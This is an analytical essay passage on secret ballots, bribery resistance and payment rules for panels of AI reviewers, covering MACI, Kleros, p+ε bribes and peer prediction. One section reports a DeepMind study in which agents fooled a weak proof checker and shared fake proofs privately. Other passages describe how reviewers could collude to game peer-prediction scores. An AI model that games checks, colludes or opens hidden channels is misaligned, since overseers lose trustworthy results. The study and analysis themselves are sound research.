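Organisers could try to use attestation themselves by admitting only reviewers that run an approved voting program in trusted hardware. The program would hold the key, cast one vote and produce no evidence of how it voted. In principle, the ballot would then be receipt-free, as long as nobody can extract secrets from the hardware and its attestations reveal nothing about the vote. But the operator of such a reviewer couldn't pass a test of complete knowledge, which is designed to exclude keys locked in hardware, so the organisers would have to choose between the two defences. If they chose the approved program,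 they would also have to prevent operators from telling their reviewers which verdict to give.

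## Privacy against auditability

A ballot that hides a vote from bribers also hides it from auditors. How much that matters depends on what the auditor wants to know:

- Is the count right?
- Was everyone who voted entitled to vote, and did they vote only once?
- How did each reviewer vote?
- Why did they vote that way?

A zero-knowledge proof can confirm the count without revealing any votes. Nullifiers can also rule out double voting without revealing votes, though someone still has to vouch for the list of voters. It is much harder to let an auditor see how an agent voted without letting a briber see it too. The reasons for a vote are no easier to share safely, because they can reveal the vote. A report that lists three fatal errors, for example, obviously comes from a reviewer who voted to reject. Removing names from the reports may not hide who wrote them, since there is evidence that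 models can recognise their own output.

PSE's *State of Private Voting 2026*, a review of twelve voting protocols, splits the check on the count in two. *Individual verifiability* means that a voter can confirm that the recorded ballots include its own. *Universal verifiability* means that anyone can confirm that the outcome matches the sum of the ballots. The methods covered so far compare as follows:

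| | Who can check the count | Who sees individual votes | What a dishonest coordinator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public ballots | Anyone | Everyone, with names, while voting is open | There is no coordinator |
| Commit-and-reveal | Anyone, after the votes are open | Everyone, with names, after the deadline | There is no coordinator |
| Anonymous ballots with nullifiers | Anyone | Everyone, without names | There is no coordinator |
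| MACI | Anyone, by checking the coordinator's proofs | The coordinator, with names | Read votes early, tell a briber who voted how, or never finish the count |
| MACI with anonymous joining | Anyone, by checking the coordinator's proofs | The coordinator, without names | Read votes early, confirm the vote of a seller who proves which key is its own, or never finish the count |

In the ordinary version of MACI, the coordinator can notice that reviewers B, C and D always vote alike and tell someone. With anonymous joining it can't, because the reviewers use new keys in each poll. This protects voters from the coordinator, but it also leaves auditors with no record of who voted how.

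### Why a checkable count tends to leave a receipt

Is it possible to have a count that anyone can check and votes that nobody can prove? Chevallier-Mames, Fouque and colleagues, in *On Some Incompatible Properties of Voting Schemes*, show that under certain assumptions it isn't. They assume that everything a voter sends is public. Reviewer A's entry *B* on the public record then depends only on who A is (*V*), its vote (*v*), its private random number (*r*) and public data (*P*):

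*B* = *h*(*V*, *v*, *r*, *P*).

The count is checkable only if this entry stands for exactly one vote. But then A can give *r* to the submitter, who can recompute *B* and find it on the record. The ElGamal ballot (8, 9) was one example, and better encryption wouldn't have prevented it.

The solution is to make the entry depend on something A can't show. In BeleniosRF this is the server's random number, and in Hirt and Sako's system it is the order of the list, which A learns over an untappable channel. Chevallier-Mames and colleagues accept that private channels may solve the problem but don't consider them a reasonable assumption in practice.

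MACI has no private channels, but the proof seems not to apply to it because the proof also assumes that everyone can tell which entry on the record is A's. MACI's ledger doesn't show who wrote a message, so A can reveal all the messages it admits to writing but can't prove that it wrote no others. This would also explain why A can prove its vote when it sends the last message in a poll, since the submitter then knows that no later message from A exists.

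Chevallier-Mames and colleagues prove a similar conflict between universal verifiability and votes that stay private forever. Suppose the panel votes 3–2 to accept. An attacker with unlimited computing power could leave out A's ballot, count the rest and get 2–2, which shows that A voted to accept. Real encryption makes this infeasible today, but in the toy system anyone can find the coordinator's private key by trying eleven numbers. If someone breaks the real encryption in thirty years, the ballots will still be on the blockchain for them to decrypt. *Adding anonymization to MACI* calls the privacy of its design unconditional, but only in the sense that it doesn't depend on the operator.

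The proof relies on the attacker being able to leave out a ballot, so it fails if the check works only with ballots from all registered voters. Chevallier-Mames and colleagues aren't sure that a system with such a check exists. A panel of five could require everyone to vote, but any reviewer could then block a verdict by not voting.

They think different votes need different protections. In a national election, lasting privacy matters more than receipt-freeness, because it is hard to buy votes on a very large scale unnoticed. In a company board vote, receipt-freeness matters more, because a shareholder with 40% of the shares may be tempted to buy the missing 10% of the votes. A panel of five reviewers is much more like the board vote.

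### Replacing the single coordinator

The most obvious weakness of MACI is that one party, the coordinator, can read all the votes. Privacy & Scaling Explorations suggested in 2024 that several parties could share the coordinator's work.

One option is to split the decryption key among guardians, as in the version 3 proposal. With *threshold decryption*, a minimum number of them must cooperate to use the key. In the toy system, the coordinator's private key is 5. To split it among three guardians, we can use the line *y* = 5 + *x*, which equals the key at *x* = 0, and give the guardians its values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 6, 7 and 8. Any two of these shares determine the line and therefore the key, but a single share reveals nothing about the key if whoever set up the line picked its slope at random.

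The guardians can decrypt A's ballot, (8, 9), without showing one another their shares. The coordinator used to compute 8⁵ = 16 to open it. Now the first guardian publishes 8⁶ = 13 and the second publishes 8⁷ = 12, all modulo 23. Since 2 × 6 − 7 = 5, anyone can combine the two numbers:

13² / 12 = 16.

The guardians can learn the tally without decrypting individual ballots. Multiplying the five encrypted ballots together gives an encryption of the product of the votes, and the guardians decrypt only that. If "accept" is coded as 2 and "reject" as 3, three accepts and two rejects give 2³ × 3² = 72, which leaves a remainder of 3. No other split of five votes leaves the same remainder, so the decrypted product reveals the tally.

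How many guardians should have to cooperate? Suppose each has a 10% chance of leaking to the submitter and a 10% chance of disappearing before the count, independently of the others:

| | Chance that the votes leak | Chance that the count stops |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 10% | 10% |
| Any 1 of 3 guardians | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Any 2 of 3 guardians | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All 3 guardians | 0.1% | 27.1% |

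Requiring two of three guardians to decrypt the votes looks best, but the guardians are unlikely to be independent when the same submitter approaches all of them. They are another small panel that someone can bribe, and nobody else will notice if two of them secretly decrypt the votes.

Adding up votes is also simpler than what MACI does, since MACI's coordinator must first throw out messages with the wrong signature or number. The Defiant's *Vitalik Buterin Endorses Interfold Privacy Protocol* describes a system in which a committee of this kind calculates on encrypted votes. So far it can only add them, because multiplication requires too much computation. According to The Defiant, Buterin mentioned work on handling more complicated votes by using penalties for cheating and "optimistic" computation, where a result usually stands unless someone challenges it.

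*Multi-party computation* is more flexible. Several computers jointly carry out a calculation on data that none of them can see in full, so in principle they could apply all of MACI's rules. Chevallier-Mames and colleagues note that it can achieve every property they consider, but only with secure channels between the participants. They also mention a scheme by Kiayias and Yung in which the voters protect ballot secrecy without a voting authority. A vote stays secret as long as not too many of the other voters collude. On a panel of five, the other four can always work out A's vote from the tally if they collude.

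A coordinator could instead keep the decryption key and run its program inside trusted hardware. This handles complicated rules more easily than a committee does, but everyone has to trust the manufacturer and hope that nobody extracts the key. Memory access patterns, which Austgen and colleagues did not account for, could also let a coordinator read votes that the hardware is supposed to hide.

### Program obfuscation

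*Obfuscation* turns a program into a scrambled version that gives the same outputs but hides how it works. The Ethereum Foundation's *Cryptographic Code Obfuscation* (2014) pointed out that this would let a public smart contract contain private data. Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography* reports that Buterin returned to the idea in June 2026, arguing that obfuscation comes close to a "trustless trusted third party" and could replace the honest middleman in almost any protocol. One of his examples is a private, collusion-resistant voting system with no trusted committee.

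The formal goal is *indistinguishability obfuscation*. If two programs always give the same output for the same input, nobody should be able to tell their obfuscated versions apart. For example, if one program computes (*x* + 1)² and another computes *x*² + 2*x* + 1, someone who receives an obfuscated version of one shouldn't be able to work out which it is.

To use this for the panel, someone would put the coordinator's decryption key inside the counting program, obfuscate the program and publish it. Anyone could then run it on the encrypted messages and get the tally, but nobody could extract the key.

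This doesn't work without a blockchain. The submitter could run the program on all the messages and get 3–2, then leave out A's messages and get 2–2. Chevallier-Mames and colleagues use the same attack in their proof, but here the submitter doesn't need unlimited computing power. The program must therefore accept only the final list of messages on the ledger. Crowdfund Insider's *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation Cryptography’s Ultimate Challenge* likewise describes the blockchain as keeping track of state and preventing duplication.

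Obfuscation requires an enormous amount of computation. The full title of *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO* (Suegami and Bottazzi, 2025) includes the phrase "roadmap for making it practical", so obfuscation wasn't practical in late 2025. Some designs also need a setup in which at least one participant honestly destroys its secret data, so they still depend on a little of the trust that obfuscation is meant to remove.

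Researchers are looking for methods that need less computation. In *Towards General-Purpose Program Obfuscation via Local Mixing*, Canetti, Chamon and colleagues make many small random changes to a program's circuit without changing what it computes. As a simple example, a circuit that adds 3 and then 4 could become one that adds 5 and then 2. They hope that after enough such changes, the circuit no longer reveals its original form. Buterin covered this approach in the last part of his series. A short Japanese news item from bitbank, *Ethereum共同創業者Vitalik氏、暗号化技術「Local Mixing」を解説*, says the approach is still in development and needs more testing before it can be used.

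A panel that needs a vote this year will have to use a committee, trusted hardware or a coordinator it trusts. Obfuscation would protect voters better than any of these. But if nobody can read the votes, an auditor can't check them, even if every reviewer on the panel would agree to disclose them.

### What secret ballots hide

Secret ballots make it harder to notice a bad reviewer. Suppose four reviewers are right 90% of the time and a fifth, D, is right only 60% of the time. If someone later establishes the truth in 20 cases, public votes would show that D was wrong in about eight and each of the others in about two.

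If only the verdicts are public, D's weakness is very hard to detect. The panel is right 97.7% of the time, compared with 99.1% if D were as good as the others. It would take hundreds of checked cases to notice the difference. A published tally would show more split votes than usual, but not who was causing them.

At the 2002 Winter Olympics, five figure skating judges allegedly agreed to put a Russian pair first in exchange for high scores in other events. The International Skating Union responded by hiding which judge gave which score. The economist Eric Zitzewitz explains the reasoning in Good Authority's *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*: judges who can secretly break a deal have less reason to make one. MACI is based on the same idea.

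The reform doesn't seem to have worked. In *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, Zitzewitz (2012) measured how much skaters gain from having a judge from their own country on the panel. He found that this advantage grew slightly after the reform, and in Good Authority he puts the increase at about 20%. His explanation is that anonymity also protects judges from outsiders who might notice their bias.

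This is weak evidence against secret ballots, though. Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity* notes that the increase wasn't statistically significant. The union changed other parts of the judging system at the same time. The measure also combines vote trading with favouritism towards a judge's own country, so anonymity could have reduced the trading but increased the favouritism enough to raise the total.

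Some arguments for openness also come from DAOs. PSE describes voters who don't have time to study every proposal and instead look at how a trusted expert voted. It also recalls a 2024 attack on the DAO Compound, when members tried to stop a malicious proposal by publicly calling for "no" votes while voting was still open. PSE doesn't think this case outweighs the benefits of privacy. PSE develops MACI, so it isn't neutral, but it reasonably points out that hiding the running tally also keeps the attacker from seeing how everyone else is voting.

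PSE's strongest argument for openness concerns delegates, who vote on behalf of others. Delegates with secret ballots can publicly support one side and vote for the other without the people they represent ever knowing. PSE suggests giving ordinary voters privacy but making delegates vote openly, as elected representatives do. AI reviewers are more like delegates than ordinary voters, because they judge on behalf of people who will rely on the verdict. They have no private political opinions to protect, so the only reason to hide their votes is to guard against bribery and pressure.

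AI reviewers can also leave much better evidence of how they worked than human reviewers can. A log may show whether reviewer C opened the data, ran the code or just accepted the submitter's summary. But if the log ends in a verdict, anyone who reads it can see what C concluded, so publishing it defeats much of the purpose of a secret ballot. C's operator could also edit or fabricate the log.

In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, Gopalakrishna (2026) built a log that avoids some of these problems. An agent can prove that a hidden number is within a limit, for instance that a client's order doesn't exceed a cap. The log stores a commitment to the number and a hash of the proof, but not the number itself. The entries form a hash chain, like MACI's messages, so nobody can change an old one without being detected. For 32-bit numbers, a proof took 6.2 milliseconds to make and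 1 millisecond to check.

The proof covers only the number that the agent committed to, so an agent that commits to a false number can still produce a valid proof. Gopalakrishna considers this a bigger obstacle than speed and proposes having trusted hardware attest where the number came from, but tested this only against a mock attestation authority. Similarly, cryptography can prove that nobody has changed a reviewer's log since C's operator committed to it, but not that the log was true.

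### One hundred agents and a faulty checker

In September 2026, Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, an experiment that bears on openness among AI agents. According to Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, the researchers gave 71 mathematical problems to 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents were told not to cheat and wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. They had a public message board, private messages, a shared library of accepted proofs and a way to report problems.

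The first accepted solution to a problem closed it for everyone else. The automatic checker was too simple to confirm that a proof established the intended statement, and one agent found a way to fool it. Its fake proofs went into the shared library, where other agents could copy the method, and agents also shared the method in private messages. It spread in about 27 minutes. By then the agents had properly solved 37 problems, and they used fake proofs to close the remaining 34.

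The agents fell into four groups:

| | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| Cheated from the start | 9 |
| Began honestly, then cheated | 5 |
| Reported or opposed the cheating | 24 |
| Never learned of it | 62 |

Nobody had told the 24 whistleblowers to look for fraud. One lost a difficult problem to another agent, found the trick in the library, warned others and refused to continue working until someone fixed the system. Another confirmed that the trick worked by testing it, then posted a warning on the public board. Several proposed better checks. But they couldn't remove a fake proof or reopen a problem, and nobody was monitoring their reports in real time.

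According to The Indian Express, DeepMind's researchers concluded that taking away agents' communication channels is a mistake because agents without legitimate channels will set up hidden ones. They argue that it is better to give agents attractive channels that people can monitor and audit.

The experiment shows that some agents will expose cheating without being asked to if they can see the evidence, but not that open channels reduce cheating. As Kumari describes it, there was no comparison group without a shared library, and the library helped to spread the trick. Even with open channels, 62 agents never learned of the cheating.

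DeepMind's experiment also didn't test open ballots. The whistleblowers could examine a fake proof and demonstrate that it was fake. A public vote is much weaker evidence, because seeing that C voted to accept doesn't show whether C took a bribe, made a mistake or was right. A panel could publish the submission, the data and any test results while keeping the votes secret. That would give whistleblowers most of what they used in the experiment without giving bribers proof of how anyone voted.

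### Showing votes later, or only to some people

Keeping a panel's votes secret and publishing them later has the same weakness as commit-and-reveal, however long the delay, because a smart contract can hold a bribe until the votes are published.

Publishing a random sample of votes isn't much better. In the earlier example with five reviewers, a submitter who could see A's vote had to offer at least 6.75 units. Suppose the panel publishes the votes from only one poll in ten, so auditors lose nine tenths of the record. The submitter can promise A 67.5 units if the poll is published and shows that A voted to accept. If A cares only about the average payment, the offer is worth the same to A as before, and it costs the submitter the same on average.

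Limiting who sees the votes makes more sense. One feature PSE looks for in a voting protocol is that it discloses a delegate's vote only to the people who delegated to it. This helps them catch a delegate who says one thing and votes for another, but the submitter could delegate a tiny amount of voting power to reviewer A and see A's vote too. PSE also considers having delegates reveal only whether they voted. That would expose lazy reviewers, but it would also let a submitter who ordered A not to vote check that A obeyed.

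For a panel that meets often, the coordinator could publish each reviewer's error rate instead of its votes. After 20 checked cases, it could use the commitments that MACI already publishes to prove in zero knowledge that reviewer D was wrong eight times. Each update would have to cover many cases, because if the score changed after every poll, anyone could work out D's latest vote from the change. A perfect score also reveals every vote, but a reviewer who is always right has presumably not sold any false verdicts.

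If a verdict later turns out to be wrong, the coordinator could show the individual votes to an independent auditor, but only in the version of MACI without anonymous joining. The auditor might sell this information to the submitter. It would be worth less if the coordinator used a proof that the auditor could have forged, as in Hirt and Sako's system, because the submitter would then have only the auditor's word for it.

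## Paying judges when the right answer is unknown

A secret ballot can make a bribe riskier, but it gives reviewer A no reason to read the submission carefully. An organiser who doesn't know the right verdict can't pay A for reaching it, and can only compare A's verdict with those of the other reviewers. The simplest rule pays A for agreeing with the majority. *Peer prediction* rules instead pay A according to how A's reports relate statistically to the others' reports.

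### Paying for agreement with the majority

The game theorist Thomas Schelling noticed that people can often coordinate without talking if one choice stands out. When he asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York, the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. *Kleros* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021) describes SchellingCoin, a payment rule Buterin based on this idea. Coin holders vote in secret on a question such as whether it rained in Paris this morning. Those in the majority gain 10% of their coins, and those in the minority lose 10%. The truth stands out, so each voter expects the others to report it and does best to report it too.

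Kleros, the blockchain court that draws jurors in proportion to their deposits, works in a similar way. It had settled more than 1,500 disputes by 2023, according to Gangemi and Manzano Kharman. The losing side can appeal, and each appeal round has one more than twice as many jurors as the last, so 3 jurors become 7, then 15. Jurors in any round who disagreed with the final ruling lose a deposit, and the other jurors in that round share the lost deposits and the fees. Suppose seven jurors each deposit 10 units and the fees total 21 units. If five voted for the final ruling, each of the five gets their deposit back plus (21 + 20) / 5 = 8.2 units.

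A juror could skip the evidence and always give the most common answer. In Kleros's first public trial, roughly 70% of all votes were for the same answer, as Kleros' *Doges on Trial Part 3* reports. A large enough deposit makes this strategy unprofitable. Let *f* be the fee per juror, *D* the deposit and *e* the cost of studying the case. An honest juror matches the ruling with probability *p* and a lazy one with probability *t*. In the model that Lesaege and colleagues use, the expected gains on all but the smallest panels are very close to

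honest: *f* − *e*

lazy: (*t* / *p*) × (*f* + *D*) − *D*.

With *f* = 3, *e* = 2, *p* = 0.9 and *t* = 0.7, the honest juror gains 1 unit. The lazy juror gains 2.33 units with no deposit, the same 1 unit with a deposit of 6, and loses money if the deposit is above 10.5.

This rule rewards jurors for predicting the ruling, even if the ruling is wrong. If A finds a subtle flaw and expects everyone else to miss it, A earns more by voting to accept. Appeals help a little, because if A alone votes to reject and a later round agrees, A collects the deposits of all the other jurors in its round. Lesaege and colleagues call this the "lone voice of reason" effect. But A benefits only if someone pays for an appeal and the new jurors see the flaw.

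### The p + ε bribe

Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, describes a bribe that Andrew Miller devised against payments of this kind. Suppose the panel of five pays each reviewer *p* = 10 units for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. The submission is wrong, and the reviewers don't care about the verdict itself. The submitter promises *p* + ε = 11 units to every reviewer that votes to accept, but only if the panel rejects. A's earnings then depend on the other four:

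| Other reviewers who accept | A votes to reject | A votes to accept |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 10 | 11 |
| Two | 10 | 10 |
| Three or four | 0 | 10 |

Accepting is never worse for A and sometimes better. The same is true for the others, so all five accept. The panel pays each of them 10 units for being in the majority, and the submitter pays nothing.

A doesn't have to believe that the attack will work, because voting to accept earns 11 units instead of 10 even if the panel rejects. Dal Bó's free bribe works on reviewers who lose something when a false result passes, by offering to pay them if their vote is decisive. Here the submitter insures A against ending up in the minority, and the panel's own reward pays A if the majority accepts.

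The reviewers must believe the submitter's promise, but a smart contract can guarantee it if the votes become public after the deadline, as they do in Kleros. Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025) study similar contracts for bribing the validators that keep a blockchain running. The submitter needs to lock up only 22 units, because at most two reviewers can vote accept and lose, and gets them back if the bribe works.

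### Making the bribe harder to offer

Buterin first considers having voters in each round decide who gets rewarded for the previous one, so that an attacker would also have to corrupt every later round. He finds that this fails if the attacker actually pays voters in one round in the distant future. Voters in the round before it will then expect to be rewarded for voting the attacker's way, so they will do so, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round back to the present.

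He prefers Paul Sztorc's proposal for large deposits, with more money at risk the closer the vote. Suppose each reviewer deposits 500 units, and reviewers in the minority lose their whole deposit after a 3–2 vote. To make accepting safe, the submitter now has to promise more than 510 units instead of more than 10, and lock up over 1,020 units instead of 22. The submitter still gets everything back if the bribe succeeds. The deposit therefore keeps out only submitters who can't raise that sum, while every honest reviewer has to lock up 500 units.

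Kleros's appeals have a similar effect, as its *Doges On Trial Curated List Observations Part 2* explains. If everyone else in a round of *M* jurors takes the bribe and a later round overturns the result, a lone dissenter collects *M* − 1 deposits. The briber must promise every juror enough to offset that possible gain, so it has to lock up roughly *M* × (*M* − 1) deposits, which is 6 for 3 jurors but 3,906 for 63. A briber can avoid this by offering to pay only the jurors in the final round. But jurors who expect an appeal, and expect the briber to lose it, have no reason to accept that offer.

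The reviewers could also collude to collect the submitter's bribe and still reject the submission. If they agree to reject by exactly 3–2, the three who reject get 10 units each from the panel and the two who accept get 11 each from the submitter, so together they earn 52 units instead of 50. Their collusion would then protect the right verdict. Buterin doubts that such agreements last, because any member who isn't sure that its vote is needed does better by accepting. Kleros suggests that jurors could enforce the plan with deposits in a smart contract.

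*Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, explains that UMA, a protocol whose token holders vote on factual questions, relies partly on paying voters in a token that would presumably lose value if people learned that the voting was corrupt. Suppose A holds tokens that would lose 50 units of value if the panel accepted the wrong result. The loss depends on the panel's verdict, so it affects A's decision only when A's vote is decisive. If A expects each of the other four judges to reject with 90% probability, that happens less than 5% of the time. An ε of 1 is no longer enough to sway A, but an ε of 2.6 is. The submitter therefore has to promise 12.6 units instead of 11, but still pays nothing if all five judges vote to accept.

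The same post argues that even the plain majority rule may resist the attack fairly well. For example, a rival bribe could obstruct the submitter. Someone who wants the right verdict can promise that, if the panel accepts, everyone who voted to reject will get 11 units. The losing side now earns 11 and the winning side 10, so each reviewer would rather be in the minority, and one of the two bribers will have to pay. This protects the panel only if somebody knows that the result is wrong and is willing to spend money to oppose it.

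None of these remedies stops someone who controls most of the votes. Buterin (2015) argues in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* that systems like these can withstand attackers up to a certain size but not larger ones. For Kleros, Lesaege and colleagues propose a final vote of all token holders, after which those who reject the outcome could split off into their own version of the court. They expect the market to treat the attacker's version as malicious, so the attacker's tokens there would lose their value. In 2021 Kleros had no formal procedure for such a split. The threat of a split also deters only attackers with many tokens to lose, and the submitter can bribe a panel without holding any.

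### What jurors did when offered the bribe

Kleros tested the p + ε bribe on real jurors in a trial called Doges on Trial. Participants built a list of pictures of "doges", the Shiba Inu dogs of an internet meme. They submitted images, challenged those they thought didn't belong and served as jurors in the disputes, as Kleros' *Doges on Trial* explains. Anyone who got a cat picture onto the list would win 2 ETH and a digital collectible, according to LexDAO's *The Case of the 50 ETH Doge*, and the organisers later raised the prize to 50 ETH.

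Some attackers wrote a promise into the submitted image, offering jurors a share of the prize. Few jurors voted for these images, perhaps because they would have had to trust the attacker to pay. In seven other disputes, smart contracts guaranteed a p + ε bribe for voting "doge". The vote counts that Kleros published give the following shares:

| | Votes for the bribed answer | Votes against | Share for the bribed answer |
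|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute 94, rounds 1–2, before the contract existed | 1 | 8 | 11% |
| Dispute 94, rounds 3–5, bribe paid only if the round proved to be the last | 30 | 69 | 30% |
| Dispute 94, round 6, the last possible round | 24 | 98 | 20% |
| Six other disputes, rounds with a guaranteed bribe | 9 | 32 | 22% |

If jurors cared only about money, almost all should have taken the guaranteed bribe, but only about a fifth did. The share was higher in rounds 3–5 of dispute 94, when jurors couldn't be sure of getting paid. In dispute 75, the bribed answer won the first two rounds. A community member then appealed, and that answer lost 0–14 in a third round where nobody offered a bribe.

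The jurors in the trial used only 49 addresses. Of the ten jurors who voted at least twice on bribed cases, eight either accepted the bribe every time or refused it every time. One of the other two refused a bribe with ε = 1 but accepted bribes with ε = 300. Kleros calculates that if half of all tokens belonged to people willing to take the bribe, a result this low would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. That calculation treats every vote as an independent draw, but Kleros suggests that the last round of dispute 94 was closer to a census of the jurors in the trial.

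Kleros suggests that so many jurors refused the bribes because the first jurors wanted the project to succeed, understanding the bribe took too much effort, and jurors feared a trapdoor in the attacker's contract. Several jurors said that the bribes were too small. Some of these reasons probably matter less for AI reviewers. A language model can easily read a payment contract, and an operator can tell it to earn as much as possible. But a model might refuse bribes because of its training. We can't tell from the trial which of these would matter more, since its jurors were people.

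### When a payment proves the vote

Paying for agreement with the majority also undoes much of what MACI achieves. Suppose the five reviewers vote through MACI, the panel announces "accept", and A receives 10 units for being in the majority. The payment proves that A voted to accept. Losing a deposit would instead prove that A voted to reject. Hiding the payments from the public doesn't help, because A can show the submitter its own account. Lesaege and colleagues acknowledge that in Kleros, payouts based on votes make it hard to stop jurors from proving how they voted.

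The panel could pay each reviewer once for 20 votes, but the payment would still largely reveal the votes of reviewers who usually agree with the majority. If reviewer A's total shows that it agreed with the majority 19 times, the submitter can be 95% sure how A voted in any one of those polls.

Removing the link between votes and payments is also hard. *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* argues that when jurors don't care about the outcome, their payments should depend somehow on their votes, or the verdict will be trivial. But the more exactly a payment depends on the vote, the better it works as a receipt showing how the juror voted.

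The court that Gangemi and Manzano Kharman propose avoids this problem by paying judges for their proposals rather than their votes. Each judge casts an encrypted vote for one of the two parties through MACI and can also propose a way to settle the dispute. The parties then vote on the proposals, each with one voice credit for every vote it received from the judges. The judge who wrote the winning proposal gets the fee and the others get nothing, however they voted, so the payment doesn't reveal anyone's vote.

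The judges' votes influence the outcome but don't settle it, because the parties use quadratic voting and can vote against proposals as well as for them. Suppose the judges favour the submitter 3–2, giving the submitter three credits and the opponent two. The submitter spends all three on one proposal, which gives it √3 = 1.73 votes. The opponent spends one credit against that proposal and one on a rival proposal. The submitter's proposal ends with 0.73 votes and the rival with 1, so the opponent wins. After a 4–1 vote, the same tactic would fail.

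This removes the receipt but also any payment for careful voting. The fee goes to the judge whose proposal does best with the parties, whether or not that proposal is just. Judges whose proposals get very low scores can also lose their place in the court, which gives judges another reason to please the parties. The submitter may not need to buy A's vote, because it can read A's proposal and pay A for a favourable one. The design also needs two opposing parties, while a panel that checks research usually has only a submitter. Gangemi and Manzano Kharman leave estimating the cost of running their system to future work.

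### Rewarding agreement that isn't automatic

A payment for agreement has another weakness. Five reviewers who accept everything always agree and earn the full reward without reading anything. One form of peer prediction deals with this by using many tasks and subtracting the agreement that would occur anyway:

score = agreement on the same task − agreement across different tasks.

For the second part, the organiser compares A's verdict on one submission with B's verdict on another. Suppose half of all submissions are correct, and A and B each judge 80% of them correctly, making their mistakes independently. On the same submission, they agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. On different submissions, they agree half the time. Honest reporting therefore earns 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. If both always accept, they agree on the same submission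 and on different ones, and earn 1 − 1 = 0.

The same approach works for any strategy in which a reviewer's report depends only on its own opinion of the submission. Let *a* be the probability that A reports "accept" when it thinks the result is right, and *b* the probability that it does so when it thinks the result is wrong. Let *c* and *d* be the same probabilities for B. The expected score is then

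0.18 × (*a* − *b*) × (*c* − *d*).

An honest reviewer has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and no other values make the difference larger, so if B is honest, A does best by being honest too. A lazy reviewer who flips a coin makes the difference 0 and earns nothing, even without a deposit. But if A and B both report the opposite of what they think, the two minus signs cancel and they earn 0.18, the same as if both were honest. An organiser would need outside evidence, such as a few known answers, to tell these two cases apart.

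The reviewers can earn much more by basing their verdicts on something unrelated to quality. Suppose they accept every submission whose hash ends in an even digit and reject the rest. Their verdicts then match on every submission but on only half of all pairs of different submissions, so they earn 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, nearly three times the honest score. If A reports honestly while the others follow the hash, A's verdicts are unrelated to theirs and A earns 0, so no reviewer has a reason to break the agreement. A secret ballot won't stop this, because the reviewers don't need to see one another's votes to enforce the agreement.

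They could also all copy A's verdicts, which earns the same 0.50. Their majority verdict would then be only as accurate as A's, which is right 80% of the time, while the majority of five independent reviewers who are each 80% accurate is right 94% of the time.

Known answers can make these schemes less attractive. If the organiser compares A's verdict with the truth, honest reporting earns 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, while following the hash earns 0. If the organiser can check only 10% of submissions but pays ten times as much for those, honest reporting earns 0.46 on average and following the hash earns 0.45, as long as the reviewers can't tell which submissions the organiser will check. But an organiser who can check that many answers has less need for peer prediction.

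Peer prediction doesn't stop the p + ε bribe either. Suppose the panel pays 10 units for agreeing with one randomly chosen reviewer, minus the cross-task part. The submitter again promises 11 units for an "accept" vote if the panel rejects its submission. A's vote on this submission hardly changes the cross-task part, so A can ignore it. If all the others reject, rejecting earns A 10 and accepting earns 11. If they all accept, rejecting earns 0 and accepting earns 10. Accepting is also never worse when the others are split, so the submitter can still get its verdict without paying the bribe.

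### Which lies the theorems cover

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply a different form of peer prediction to language models. Their score can handle long written answers as well as yes-or-no verdicts. One model, the *source*, answers a question, and another, the *target*, answers the same question. A third model, the *expert*, estimates how likely the target's answer was, first without seeing the source's answer and then after seeing it. The source earns

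log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

The score is high if the source's answer made the target's answer easier to predict. With balanced questions and 80% accurate judges, as before, the expert initially gives each verdict a probability of 0.5. After seeing the source's verdict, it gives a probability of 0.68 to the target agreeing and 0.32 to it disagreeing. Using base-2 logarithms, the source earns log₂(0.68 / 0.5) = 0.44 if they agree and log₂(0.32 / 0.5) = −0.64 if they don't, for an average of about 0.10. A source that always says "accept" doesn't help the expert predict the target's verdict, so it earns 0.

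Qiu and colleagues' first theorem extends an earlier result by Schoenebeck and Yu. It assumes that all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. It also assumes that each participant has one private answer and can base its report only on that answer. Under these assumptions, no participant gains by lying if everyone else is honest. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only its own. No other equilibrium pays any participant more.

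The theorem therefore rules out any gain from a joint plan to accept everything or to give vaguer answers. It doesn't cover plans that use a shared outside signal or in which the reviewers tell one another their answers. The table applies both scores to the strategies above:

| What the reviewers do | Agreement score | Qiu and colleagues' score | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report their own opinions | 0.18 | 0.10 | Yes |
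| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | Yes, and this pays less than honesty |
| Report the opposite of their opinions | 0.18 | 0.10 | Yes, and this pays the same as honesty |
| Copy A | 0.50 | 1 | No |
| Follow the last digit of the hash | 0.50 | 1 | No |

The shared beliefs are also unrealistic, since different models learn from different data. A second theorem drops this assumption but requires that everyone's beliefs come from the same distribution and don't differ too wildly. Honesty is then close to an equilibrium, in the sense that nobody can gain more than a small amount ε by lying alone, if there are enough participants and experts. With probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have at least

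16(*I* + *L*) / ε × log((*I* + *L*) / ε + *K* / δ)

of each. Here *K* is the number of possible answers, *I* limits how strongly any two answers can be related, and *L* limits how much beliefs can differ. With two possible answers, *I* = *L* = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 1,300 participants and as many experts. A passage in the proof has ε² in place of ε, which would require several times more. A panel of five is far too small for this guarantee to apply.

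The second theorem, unlike the first, doesn't show that the honest equilibrium has the highest payoff of all equilibria. Qiu and colleagues state that their theorems cover participants who deceive on their own, not collusion.

### Tests on language models

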